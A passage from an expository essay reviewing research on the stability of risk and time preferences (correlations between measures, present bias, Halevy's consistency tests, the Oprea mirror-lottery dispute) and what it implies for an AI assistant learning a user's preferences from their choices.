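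The students' exponents correlated at 0.34 with their self-rated willingness to take risks in general, and at 0.27 with their self-rated willingness to take financial risks. The correlations for driving, sport and leisure, and health were between 0.07 and 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. A second sample of 128 people showed much the same pattern. The researchers relied on self-ratings and didn't observe anyone driving or smoking. They chose these questions because earlier work had linked the answers to real behaviour, but the questionnaire could still partly explain the weak correlations.

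### Why better measurement does not bring agreement

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures. Some of this disagreement must come from noise, because two noisy measures of the same trait can't correlate perfectly. Their highest expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for a self-rating and a behavioural task is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum gives a rough estimate of how closely the measures would agree without noise. The table applies this correction to the average correlations from Bagaïni and colleagues.

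| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Ceiling set by noise | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Self-rating and behavioural task | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-rating and frequency measure | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Frequency measure and behavioural task | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

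Self-ratings and frequency measures correlate at only 0.06. Both are fairly reliable and could correlate at 0.60 if they captured the same trait, so noise can't explain the low correlation. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that the reliability of measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. More of the variation was explained by whether two measures concerned the same area of life (11.2%) and whether they belonged to the same category (7.5%).

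Twelve tasks would therefore help the assistant much less than the Spearman–Brown formula suggests. They would raise the expected correlation between the user's task score and a self-rating from 0.15 to about 0.27, and an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.30. The assistant would then have a very precise measure of how the user behaves in tasks of this sort, but could still predict little about how the user would answer a question about risk.

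The corrected figure of 0.80 for two behavioural tasks seems to suggest that noise causes most of the disagreement between them, but it may be unreliable because dividing by a number as small as 0.25 magnifies any error. The nine behavioural measures that Frey and colleagues used were more stable, with an average correlation of 0.46 over six months, but they correlated with one another at only 0.08, or about 0.17 after the same correction. The gap between the two corrected figures may come from the choice of tasks, since those in the surveys were nearly all financial, whereas Frey and colleagues also included a card game, the balloon task and a simulation of road traffic.

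Different ways of measuring risk aversion can give different results even when all the questions are about the same pension. For *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers. The members picked one of four pensions, made five choices between a safer and a riskier pension, and then divided €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment at various interest rates. The median coefficient of relative risk aversion was 3.11 by the first method, 5.55 by the second and 0.23 by the third. A member with these coefficients would swap an even chance of a pension of €1,000 or €2,000 a month for a sure €1,258, €1,154 or €1,480 a month, respectively.

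The ranking of members also changed between methods. The first two methods had a correlation of 0.46, but the third had a correlation of 0.01 with each of them. This may be because the third method involves no risk. Both payments are certain, and researchers infer caution from how evenly people spread money over time. Goossens and colleagues offer random answering as a simpler explanation. In a simulation, they reproduced the overall disagreement by choosing half of the answers to each method at random. Members typically reported being equally sure of their answers to all three methods. The disagreement matters in practice because Dutch law was about to require pension funds to measure their members' risk preferences and take them into account when investing.

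Other disagreements probably arise because the measures capture different things. Someone without a car can't drive recklessly, and a heavy smoker may be addicted rather than tolerant of risk, so reported habits reflect opportunity and addiction as well as attitude. Results on behavioural tasks may also depend on how good people are with numbers.

Risk preference may also have more parts than one exponent can describe. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) used choices with real payoffs to measure two other attitudes, prudence and temperance, in 658 German pupils. In economics, a prudent person would rather face an unavoidable risk when richer than when poorer. A temperate person would rather face two independent risks in different circumstances than both at once. Prudence was strongly related to the pupils' self-reported health-related behaviour, especially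 compulsive smartphone use, but risk aversion was not. Self-ratings predicted behaviour more often than measured risk aversion did. They were about as closely related to prudence and temperance as to risk aversion, which would explain why a vague question can outperform a paid lottery. The results also count against the assistant's formula x^a, in which a alone determines how prudent and temperate the user is.

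### A general willingness to take risks

The low correlations don't rule out a common underlying trait, just as a modest correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic scores doesn't rule out general intelligence. Frey and colleagues looked for such a trait by giving 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in day-long sessions in Basel and Berlin. They used a statistical model that splits the variation in each measure into a part common to all the measures, a part specific to an area such as health or investing, and a remainder.

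They did find a general factor, which they call R. Among the 109 people who came back for a second session six months later, R had a correlation of 0.85 between sessions, compared with an average of 0.68 for single self-ratings. The factors for specific areas of life were less stable than R. Combining more measures doesn't guarantee this much stability, as the combined lottery score showed.

But R explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks, so it summarises what people say about their attitudes and habits. The whole model explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, whereas similar models explain about 50% of the variation in intelligence tests. When Frey and colleagues applied a stricter rule for including measures, only 13 remained, and none was a behavioural task. They also averaged each person's rank across the nine behavioural measures, and the pattern was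 almost identical to one from random rankings.

R could partly measure self-image, since people who think of themselves as daring may say so on every questionnaire. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence from research on impulsivity. Self-reports of impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of the same person, while behavioural tasks correlate with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Self-reports of impulsivity and self-control also predict outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks do. This makes it unlikely that R measures only self-image, though impulsivity isn't quite the same as willingness to take risks.

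R is the strongest support in this literature for the fixed-parameter view, because something about people's approach to risk clearly lasts. But a high score on R shows only that the user is more willing to take risks than most people. The assistant can't use it to work out whether a lower deductible is worth an extra $100 a year to that user. A lottery task produces an exponent that the assistant could use for this, but the exponent may apply only to lotteries.

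### Caution in real insurance choices

Insurance records avoid some of these problems because they show what people did with their own money in a familiar setting. *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) compared the deductibles that the same households chose for home and car insurance. The study rejected the hypothesis that each household had one level of risk aversion, and many households appeared more cautious about the home than about the car. The estimates of risk aversion assume that households know their true chances of a claim and maximise expected utility. A family that overestimated the chance of a burst pipe would look more risk averse about its home even if its attitude to risk was the same for both.

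Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, used a less demanding test that needs fewer assumptions. They asked whether people who take more risk than their colleagues in one area also do so in others. Their data covered 12,752 American employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa, who made five insurance choices (health, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability) and decided how to invest their contributions to a 401(k), a retirement account run through the employer. Alcoa had introduced new benefits in 2004, so most of the insurance choices were fresh. Within each area, the options differed almost only in how much financial risk the employee bore.

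The choices were positively correlated. An employee's other insurance choices had about four times as much power to predict a given insurance choice as detailed demographics such as age and income. The insurance choices were much more closely related to each other than the laboratory tasks were. The 401(k) decision was only weakly related to the insurance choices, although the link was stronger among employees who were older, earned more or seemed more financially sophisticated.

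Einav and colleagues also estimated that a single risk-aversion parameter could explain the choices of only about 30% of employees in all six areas, even though their model allowed caution to vary between areas as long as it shifted equally for everyone. The other 70% made choices that were more cautious relative to their colleagues' in some areas than in others, in ways the model couldn't accommodate. Some of them may have had private information about their health, or may not have read the information about their options.

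Knowing which health plan the user had chosen would give the assistant useful evidence about which home deductible to choose and much weaker evidence about how to invest for retirement. But the assistant knows only about the $12 warranty, and the size of the stakes matters. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking of households by caution was stable across choices with similar stakes but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

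Typical levels of caution can still look similar at small and large stakes. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* found that more than 94% of households chose one of the two lowest of six home-insurance deductibles, and that 77% insured their home for at least its full replacement cost. Under expected utility, the deductibles imply a median coefficient of relative risk aversion of 108, and the coverage limits imply a median of at least 112. Medians can match even if individual households change rank, so this is compatible with the unstable rankings. But many economists consider a coefficient of 10 high, and both medians are more than ten times that. The model explained most households' small and large choices much better once it allowed them to overestimate small probabilities. If that explanation is right, a tendency to overestimate the chance of unlikely losses is part of what carries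 over from one insurance decision to another. An assistant that estimated only risk aversion would mistake that tendency for a dislike of risk.

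## Are attitudes to delay any steadier?

Time preference has a counterpart to Rabin's theorem. The impatience implied by the $6 delivery fee made saving look pointless when compounded over a year, and even milder impatience does the same. Suppose the user values $100 tomorrow the same as $99 today and discounts exponentially, so each extra day of waiting removes another 1%. Then $100 in a year is worth 100 × 0.99³⁶⁵, or about $2.55, today, and $1 million in ten years is worth less than a millionth of a cent.

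Starting from a long-run choice doesn't work either. Someone who values $100 in a year at $95 today discounts it by only about 0.014% per day, so they would turn down $99.98 today for $100 tomorrow. Many people save for retirement and also pay extra for next-day delivery, and no single δ describes both habits. The problem is the assumption that a day's wait reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whenever it happens.

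### Hyperbolic discounting and present bias

Two other discount functions drop that assumption. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of D has the weight

1 / (1 + kD)

where a higher k means more impatience. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* uses this form to measure how children choose between money now and more money after anything from six hours to five years. If k is 0.01 a day, the first day of waiting removes about 1% of a reward's value, but a day's wait a year from now removes only about 0.2%. The $100 in a year is then worth about $21.50.

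In the quasi-hyperbolic or β–δ form, an immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t periods away has a weight of

β · δᵗ

This β is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann rule. If it is below 1, every delayed reward loses a fixed share of its value because it isn't immediate. This loss is present bias, and the remaining value falls exponentially with delay.

The β–δ form explains the headphone choice much more plausibly. If β is 0.925 and δ is 0.97 a year, the user would pay about $6 to have the headphones now instead of in four days, yet would value $1,000 next year at about $897 instead of 81 cents. But this works only if the faster delivery counts as immediate. If it took even a day or two, β would reduce the value of both deliveries equally, and the assistant would again infer an absurdly low δ.

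Present bias can also make people reverse their choices. Someone with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 values $110 tomorrow at 0.7 × 110, or $77, so they take $100 today instead. If both payments move 30 days further away, the $110 is still worth $77 to them but the $100 is worth only $70, so they prefer to wait for the $110. If their β and δ are still the same on day 30, they will change their mind and take the $100.

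*Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015) found this pattern among low-to-moderate-income people at a free tax-preparation centre in Boston. About 55% preferred $35 today to $50 in a month, but only about 40% preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven. Meier and Sprenger estimated an average β of 0.71 and an average δ of 0.954 a month. These values describe the choices over months reasonably well, but they would make $1 million in thirty years worth about 3 cents today. β accounts for the difference between now and later, but the assistant still can't apply a δ estimated over months to a pension decades away.

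### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The Boston answers also don't show that anybody broke a plan, because each person answered both questions on the same day. To see whether people keep their plans, an experimenter has to ask them again when the later date arrives. Halevy did this in *Time Consistency* (2015) with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, and distinguished three properties that researchers often treat as one.

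In an experiment by Halevy's team, each student chose repeatedly between $100 and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later. The point at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much they needed in order to wait. On the first day, the students made these choices for a week's wait starting that day and for a week's wait starting in four weeks. Four weeks later, when the second wait was about to begin, they made the choices for that wait again. The experiment took place in weekly tutorials that the students had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort.

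A student is stationary if the two first-day figures match, so only the length of the wait matters, not when it starts. A student is time invariant if the figure for an immediate $100 is the same on both dates. A student is time consistent if they give the same figure for a pair of payments in advance as when the earlier payment is due, and so stick to their plan. Any two of these properties imply the third, because if two pairs among the three figures match, all three are equal. Halevy proves the same result for preferences over payments at any dates.

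| Properties the student satisfied | Students (of 117) |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) |
| Stationary only | 25 (21%) |
| Time invariant only | 12 (10%) |
| Time consistent only | 15 (13%) |
| None | 24 (21%) |

Of the students, 56% were stationary, 45% time invariant and 48% time consistent. Exponential discounting with a fixed δ, which IRL usually assumes, requires all three properties.

Stable β–δ preferences are still inconsistent. Someone who has them is time invariant but not stationary, so they make and break the same plan every month. This pattern was rare in Halevy's study, where only 3 of the 117 students were time invariant and present-biased on the first day.

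The 25 students who were only stationary looked like perfect exponential discounters on the first day but later departed from their plans. A lack of cash may explain some of these cases. Among the students who took every immediate payment on one of the lists for an immediate $100, only 4 of 25 were time invariant, which would make sense if they needed the money more on one date than the other.

The 15 students who were only time consistent kept to their plans, even though their attitude to an immediate wait shifted. One of them might ask for $106 to wait a week starting today and $103 to wait a week starting next month, then still ask for $103 when next month came. Halevy suggests that some students distrusted the experimenter at first, which made any future payment look risky.

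If the assistant gave its user a questionnaire on a single day, it could test only for stationarity. In this experiment, 62% of the students who passed that test kept to their plans, as did 29% of those who failed it. The result would therefore be informative, but not enough to predict whether the user will stick to a savings plan. Failing the test also isn't always irrational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. Someone who needs money before a wedding in June can fail the test because the date matters to them, and still have consistent preferences until June.

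Some of these failures are probably noise, because a student with fixed preferences who slipped by one line on a list would fail at least two of the three tests. If differences of up to $1 don't count, the share of students with all three properties rises from 35% to 48%. Among the time-inconsistent students, 61% became more impatient when the moment arrived, which is not significantly different from the 50% that careless answering would produce. But the average sum that students required to delay an immediate $100 by a week rose from $103.68 to $104.92 between the two dates, too large a change to be noise.

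### From 0% to thousands of percent

In *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed three decades of research and found "spectacular variation" in discount rates between studies. According to Meier and Sprenger, the annual rates in that review ranged from 0% to thousands of percent, and Frederick and his colleagues attributed at least part of the spread to differences in method and in the people tested.

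Discount rates can differ almost as much within one group on one afternoon. Halevy's students needed an average of 3.7% extra to wait a week for $100, but 5.9% extra to wait a week for $10. Compounded over a year, these are interest rates of about 560% and 1,900%. Economists call this the magnitude effect. Because of it, an assistant that plans a user's pension based on how impatient they were when buying headphones will overestimate their impatience about large sums.

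People also discount gains more steeply than losses, which is called the sign effect. Someone might want an extra $10 to wait a month for a $100 refund, but offer only $2 to put off a $100 bill for a month. An assistant that learned δ from how its user waits for refunds would misjudge the user's attitude to debt. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* tested both effects and three related ones, including present bias, on 13,629 people in 61 countries. All five occurred at consistent rates across the sample, and people on lower incomes did not differ significantly from the rest.

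Even the way a question describes the wait affects people's answers. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* found that people's discount rates were about a third lower when the question gave the date of the later payment than when it gave the number of days. Each person's answers were still fairly repeatable, with the same 31 people's rates correlating at 0.70 between two sessions. An assistant that always asked in days would therefore get steady answers without discovering that its user would look more patient if it asked in dates.

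These effects are regular enough that a learner could include the amount, the sign and the wording in its model. A learner that leaves them out will treat predictable differences as random error, and its estimate of δ will depend on which questions it asked.

### Money and effort

Most of these experiments offer money, which is a flawed measure of impatience because people don't have to spend it on the day they receive it. Someone with savings who is offered $100 today or $110 in a week could choose the later payment, spend $100 of their savings today and end up $10 ahead, however eager they are to spend now. Choices between payments may therefore depend more on a person's access to cash than on how they value the present. Tedious tasks are a better test because people experience the tedium when they do the work.

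In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found in experiments that subjects showed very little time inconsistency in choices about money but considerably more present bias in dividing up work. Subjects' present bias about work also predicted their demand for a binding commitment to a plan. This suggests that the experiment measured something that mattered to people beyond the choice itself, and that some of them knew they were biased.

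Halevy suspects the contrast comes from the experiment's design. The subjects made their early decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online, and the two sets of decisions had different chances of taking effect. In a follow-up experiment that gave both sets the same chance, the gap between early and later decisions about work was significant only at high interest rates.

Newer evidence suggests that uncertainty about which decision will count may hide present bias rather than create it. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide roughly thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They chose once two days ahead and again when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when their decision was certain to take effect. Most experiments carry out only one of a person's choices, picked at random. If Reddinger's result holds generally, such experiments may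 understate how strongly an immediate and certain reward tempts people.

Two reviews of the literature agree that people are present-biased on average, but they differ on how much the type of reward matters. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles. All used a method in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, instead of choosing one date or the other. The estimates varied a lot, mainly according to whether the reward was money. There was some sign that researchers were more likely to report results showing present bias, and correcting for this weakened the contrast between money and other rewards.

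In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) covered 86 studies and found a clearer gap between money and other rewards. The average β for money was 0.938 after correction for selective reporting. For other rewards, where Cheung and colleagues found no selective reporting, it was 0.750, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Ignoring δ, a person with a β of 0.938 needs about $107 later to give up $100 now, while a person with a β of 0.750 needs a third more of the reward to wait for it. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for food and other things people consume.

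Saving for retirement means consuming less now, so the larger bias may be more relevant to the assistant even though it handles only money. A user whose choices between payments suggest hardly any present bias might still empty the account when a holiday comes up.

### Testing the same people again

Meier and Sprenger ran their experiment at the Boston centre in two consecutive tax seasons, with real payments for one person in ten. As a group, the participants behaved almost identically both times. The estimate of β changed by less than 0.01, and the estimate of δ was the same to three decimal places. This is good evidence that some of the wide variation in discount rates between studies comes from differences in methods and samples.

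Individuals were less steady. Among the 203 people with usable answers in both years, 73% of single choices stayed the same, and the correlation between years was 0.46. That correlation partly reflects people at the extremes, since in the full sample 23% never chose a later payment and 16% never chose a sooner one. The correlation was 0.36 for β and only 0.25 for δ. Meier and Sprenger had only three switching points from which to calculate each person's β and δ, so one careless answer could change either value a lot. Changes in income, employment or family didn't predict whose answers would change, which suggests error more than any obvious change in people's lives.

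In the wider literature, measures of discounting are more repeatable than this. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) combined 262 measures from 30 publications and found an average correlation of 0.67 between test and retest. The average level of discounting barely changed. These results cover both delay discounting and probability discounting, which measures how much value a reward loses as it becomes less likely. Reliability was highest for delay discounting, for adults, for money and for retests within a month. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites earlier work by Kirby that found higher correlations than the average, 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year.

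On these numbers, attitudes to delay look much steadier than attitudes to risk. The assistant would reach a reliability of 0.8 by averaging two discounting tests, but would need twelve of the behavioural risk tasks that Bagaïni and colleagues reviewed. However, self-ratings of risk did almost as well as discounting tests.

But part of that advantage probably comes from how researchers measure the two attitudes. The risk figures come from large general surveys with rounds often years apart, while many discounting studies retest people within weeks. It is fairer to compare the two within the same study. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found high reliability in its choice tasks for both discount rates and risk. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* tested the same people at three points in time and found correlations from 0.52 to 0.59 for delay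 and from 0.38 to 0.61 for probability. These ranges overlap so much that delay has at most a small advantage.

Frequent measurement can also reveal changes that two widely spaced tests would miss. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand tested the same people repeatedly and found that each person's discounting varied systematically over fairly short periods. If the assistant measured its user's patience only once, it could easily mistake a temporary state for a lasting preference.

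Even a discount rate that is stable over time may not apply to every area of life. Meier and Sprenger cite earlier research that found little or no correlation between measured time preferences and diet or exercise. This limits what the assistant can infer about other areas from a financial choice, though it doesn't prove that patience itself varies by area, because diet and exercise also depend on many other things.

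### Patience after an earthquake

A major shock can change how patient people are for years. This is hard to measure because disasters also leave people short of money, and someone who needs cash this week will choose the smaller, sooner payment however patient they usually are. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) separated the two explanations by looking at spending as well as survey answers. Both a shortage of money and a loss of patience make people sound more impatient in a survey. But people who are short of money spend the same or less, while people who have become more impatient spend more if they have savings to draw on.

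Molnar and colleagues applied this test to the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, using a Bank of Italy survey with two rounds before it and two after. They compared households that felt the earthquake but whose homes were undamaged with households at similar distances from the epicentre that felt no shaking. This comparison was possible because uneven geology carried the seismic waves further in some directions than in others. The shaken households gave more impatient answers and spent about 11% more on everyday goods and services, which they paid for out of their savings. Both changes lasted for the three years after the earthquake.

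The households' attitudes to risk also shifted, but returned to their earlier level within two rounds of the survey, so in this case attitudes to delay were less stable. Fear of an early death is unlikely to explain the change in attitudes to delay, since a 40-year-old would have had to halve their estimate of the years they had left. The change was largest among elderly people and people in poor health, which fits with stress having an effect, though Molnar and colleagues accept that beliefs about the future are hard to separate from preferences.

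An assistant that manages its user's money can observe both kinds of evidence. Suppose the user starts paying for faster delivery and asks to lower their pension contributions. If their other spending is falling and the account is nearly empty, they are probably short of cash, and the old δ may still be right once the money returns. If their spending is rising while the account has plenty of money in it, their patience may really have changed. But people also spend more for many other reasons, such as a new baby or a pay rise. Molnar and colleagues could rule out many of these by comparing the shaken households with similar ones nearby, but an assistant with only one user can't make that comparison.

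## Could a stable preference lie beneath noisy choices?

A defender of fixed parameters can accept nearly all of the evidence so far and still believe that each person has lasting tastes. Stigler and Becker explained odd behaviour by hidden changes in prices or incomes, but a defender can explain it by mistakes instead. To value a gamble or a delayed payment, people have to combine several numbers in their heads, and they often do it badly. In its strongest form, the view is that choices come from fixed parameters for risk and delay, plus systematic calculation errors. A learner should then estimate the tastes and the errors together, and act on the tastes.

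The Boltzmann rule already allows for errors, but it assumes that people make an error less often the more they would lose by it. Someone who has stopped paying attention might offer $20 for a ticket worth $2.50 as readily as they would offer $3. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule can't easily account for such answers as errors, so it will tend to attribute them to unusual tastes.

### How careless answers imitate a taste

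Suppose the user is indifferent to risk, so that any gamble is worth its average payoff to them. The assistant repeatedly asks them to price a 10% chance of $25, on a scale from $0 to $25. They work out the right answer, $2.50, 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time they pick a point on the scale at random, which averages $12.50. Their average answer is

0.7 × $2.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $5.50

For a 90% chance of $25, the right answer is $22.50 and the average is

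0.7 × $22.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $19.50

So the user appears to seek risk when the prize is unlikely and avoid it when the prize is likely. If the $25 is a loss, the same calculation makes them appear to avoid risk when the loss is unlikely and seek it when the loss is likely. Psychologists call these four results the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory explains the pattern by probability weighting, which means valuing gambles as if small probabilities were larger, and large ones smaller, than they are, but this user doesn't weight probabilities that way.

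If the assistant assumes utility of the form x^a, it will infer an a of 1.52 from the first average and 0.42 from the second, when the true value is 1. Asking a thousand more questions would make both estimates more precise without correcting them. But the user's median answers would be exactly $2.50 and $22.50, because the careless answers are a minority. The difference between the mean and the median became important in the dispute over the experiments described next.

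### Lotteries with the risk taken out

To separate errors from tastes, a researcher needs questions with a correct answer. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, created some by removing the risk from lotteries and leaving their descriptions almost unchanged. Subjects saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay out what was inside. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter would open all 100 boxes, add up the money and pay out the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A person's attitude to risk doesn't affect what a mirror is worth, so anyone who prices this one at $19 has made a mistake.

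In the main experiment, 184 online subjects valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. Ten of the lotteries offered a gain or loss of $25, eight with a low or high probability and two at even odds. The other two mixed a gain with a loss. Some subjects started with the lotteries and others with the mirrors, and none knew that the other set would follow.

The fourfold pattern appeared in both lotteries and mirrors, and was about 97% as strong in the mirrors. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong. To measure it, Oprea used sets in which half the boxes each contained a $10 loss, and asked how much each of the other boxes had to contain before subjects would accept the set. As a mirror, the set guarantees a profit if the winning boxes contain more than $10 each, but subjects on average still required more than that.

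People who showed the pattern in one version also tended to show it in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of subjects showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, the result that a theory based purely on attitudes to risk would predict for everyone. When asked afterwards, 75% said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

Further experiments brought the total to 673 subjects. Making the arithmetic easier by using 4 boxes instead of 100 had little effect. Oprea therefore thinks people fall back on a rough shortcut more because setting up the sums takes effort than because the sums are hard. When the subjects were students and the stakes were five times higher, the fourfold pattern weakened in both versions. In the mirrors, it was 82% as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

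The headphone warranty cost $12 and covered a 10% chance of losing $80. The mirror of that risk is a certain charge of $8, described as the average of 100 boxes, ten of which each contain an $80 loss. If the user would also pay $12 to avoid the certain charge, then the assistant can't treat the extra $4 they paid above the warranty's expected payout as evidence that they dislike risk.

### Did the subjects know there was no risk?

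Uri Simonsohn, Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed Oprea's data, and Simonsohn presented the results on the research blog Data Colada. Before each half of the experiment, subjects had answered four multiple-choice questions about how the lotteries or mirrors in that half would pay, and 75% got at least one of the eight wrong. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median price of a mirror was its expected value, while the median prices of lotteries followed prospect theory. Most people in this group individually showed both patterns.

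Simonsohn and his colleagues suspect that some of the others mistook mirrors for lotteries and some answered more or less at random. About 21% of subjects gave incoherent answers, such as pricing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answering could also explain why the pattern was correlated across lotteries and mirrors, since someone who clicks carelessly through one will probably do the same with the other.

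Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train subjects, not to test them. Subjects had to correct each mistake before moving on, and the error rate on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. Even among subjects who made no errors, the mean price of every mirror differed from its expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong as in the full sample. Oprea called the median a "knife's edge" statistic that a small change in the data could overturn.

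Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replied that this was true only of a median pooled across all the tasks. When he resampled the data 150 times, the median for most individual mirrors was the same every time.

We would expect both sets of results if most of the error-free group priced the mirrors correctly and a minority answered carelessly. In the earlier example, the mean rose from $2.50 to $5.50 when 30% of answers were careless, but the median didn't change. Oprea also points out that about 75% of the departures from expected value, in mirrors and lotteries alike, were in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers would be just as lopsided. On a scale from $0 to $25, 90% of them would be above the correct price for a 10% chance, and 75% above that for a 25% chance.

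This may not trouble Oprea much, since he says in *Reply to Data Colada* that the mirrors were designed to measure exactly what Simonsohn calls measurement error. So the two agree that people who don't think carefully can produce the fourfold pattern without any unusual taste for risk, but they disagree about how much of the pattern in other experiments comes from careless thinking. Simonsohn's figures on incoherent answers suggest that there was far less careless thinking in earlier studies. If so, Oprea's results can't explain those studies away.

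Simpler questions with two options might have settled the matter, because random answers to them pull the result towards 50:50 and can't create a majority. But the two experiments that used such questions had conflicting results. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found nearly identical choices over mirrors and lotteries. According to Data Colada, Wu found large differences, with people more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones in lotteries but not in mirrors.

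### A larger experiment

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 subjects. In the risky tasks, people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was $1 more than the lottery's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 less in the rest, so someone indifferent to risk would choose the sure sum half the time. In the riskless versions, both options paid a guaranteed amount, but subjects had to calculate one of them, for example as 0.8 × $30.

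Before each choice, some subjects also filled in a table showing what each option could pay and how likely each payment was. These tables showed directly whether someone had mistaken a riskless task for a risky one. In another experiment, with 1,200 subjects, Bernheim and colleagues described the riskless tasks much as Oprea had, and reminded half the subjects that these tasks involved no risk.

| Group | Chose the safe option in risky tasks | Chose the matching option in riskless tasks |
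|---|---|---|
| Filled in the tables after all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| Filled in the tables before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's format, no errors in the quiz | 81% | 49% |

The more clearly people understood that a task had no risk, the closer they came to 50% in the riskless tasks. Their caution in the risky tasks hardly changed, and it was strongest among those who made no errors on the quiz. Among people who filled in the tables first, those who had mistaken a riskless task for a risky one chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the rest. Errors in the training questions also predicted later misunderstandings, even though subjects had received corrections. This counts against Oprea's argument that the training had removed the confusion, though it comes from an experiment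 with a different quiz.

These results make it harder to dismiss caution about small sums as miscalculation, because the caution was at least as strong among people who understood the question. Rabin showed that no sensible utility curve over final wealth can produce such caution. The cautious choices could still be mistakes, though. Even in the riskless tasks, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly, so this check misses some errors. It also wouldn't detect someone who understood the gamble but forgot about the rest of their wealth. Bernheim and colleagues didn't test loss aversion, so that part of Oprea's case remains open.

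### Is an error still a preference?

Peter Wakker (2025) thinks Oprea's conclusions wouldn't follow even if the data were beyond dispute. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, he accepts that riskless tasks can produce the same patterns as lotteries, but argues that this supports probability weighting and loss aversion. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed prospect theory, never said that these patterns were rational or unique to risk. They derived them from general features of perception, such as our greater sensitivity to changes than to absolute levels, and wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". On this account, finding the same patterns where there is no risk is not a problem for prospect theory.

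Much of this disagreement is about what "preference" means. Economists usually use the word for whatever a person's choices reveal, including mistakes. Oprea uses it only for the ranking that matters for the person's welfare. He has since said that the paper supports one long-standing interpretation of prospect theory and doesn't reject the theory.

Wakker's position is useful to a designer of learning systems because it separates describing people's choices from deciding how to act on them. He cites earlier work with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto that used prospect theory to remove probability weighting and loss aversion from people's observed choices to find their underlying preferences. An assistant could similarly include probability weighting in its behavioural model, where it helps explain what the user did, but leave it out of the reward function it uses to choose on the user's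 behalf.

### Delay without waiting

The case for error is stronger for attitudes to delay. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) replaced each month of waiting for a payment with a step of arithmetic. Instead of valuing $50 in 12 months, subjects valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each step removed 4% of what was left. They would receive the money straight away, so the correct answer was 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64, however impatient they were.

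The 500 subjects still behaved like hyperbolic discounters, undervaluing payments that shrank a few times and overvaluing payments that shrank many times. When the delays were real (though the payments were hypothetical), the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, where nobody had to wait for anything, it fell by 4.8 points, 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ model to the mirrors, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96, but also a β of 0.85, which researchers would normally take as clear evidence of present bias.

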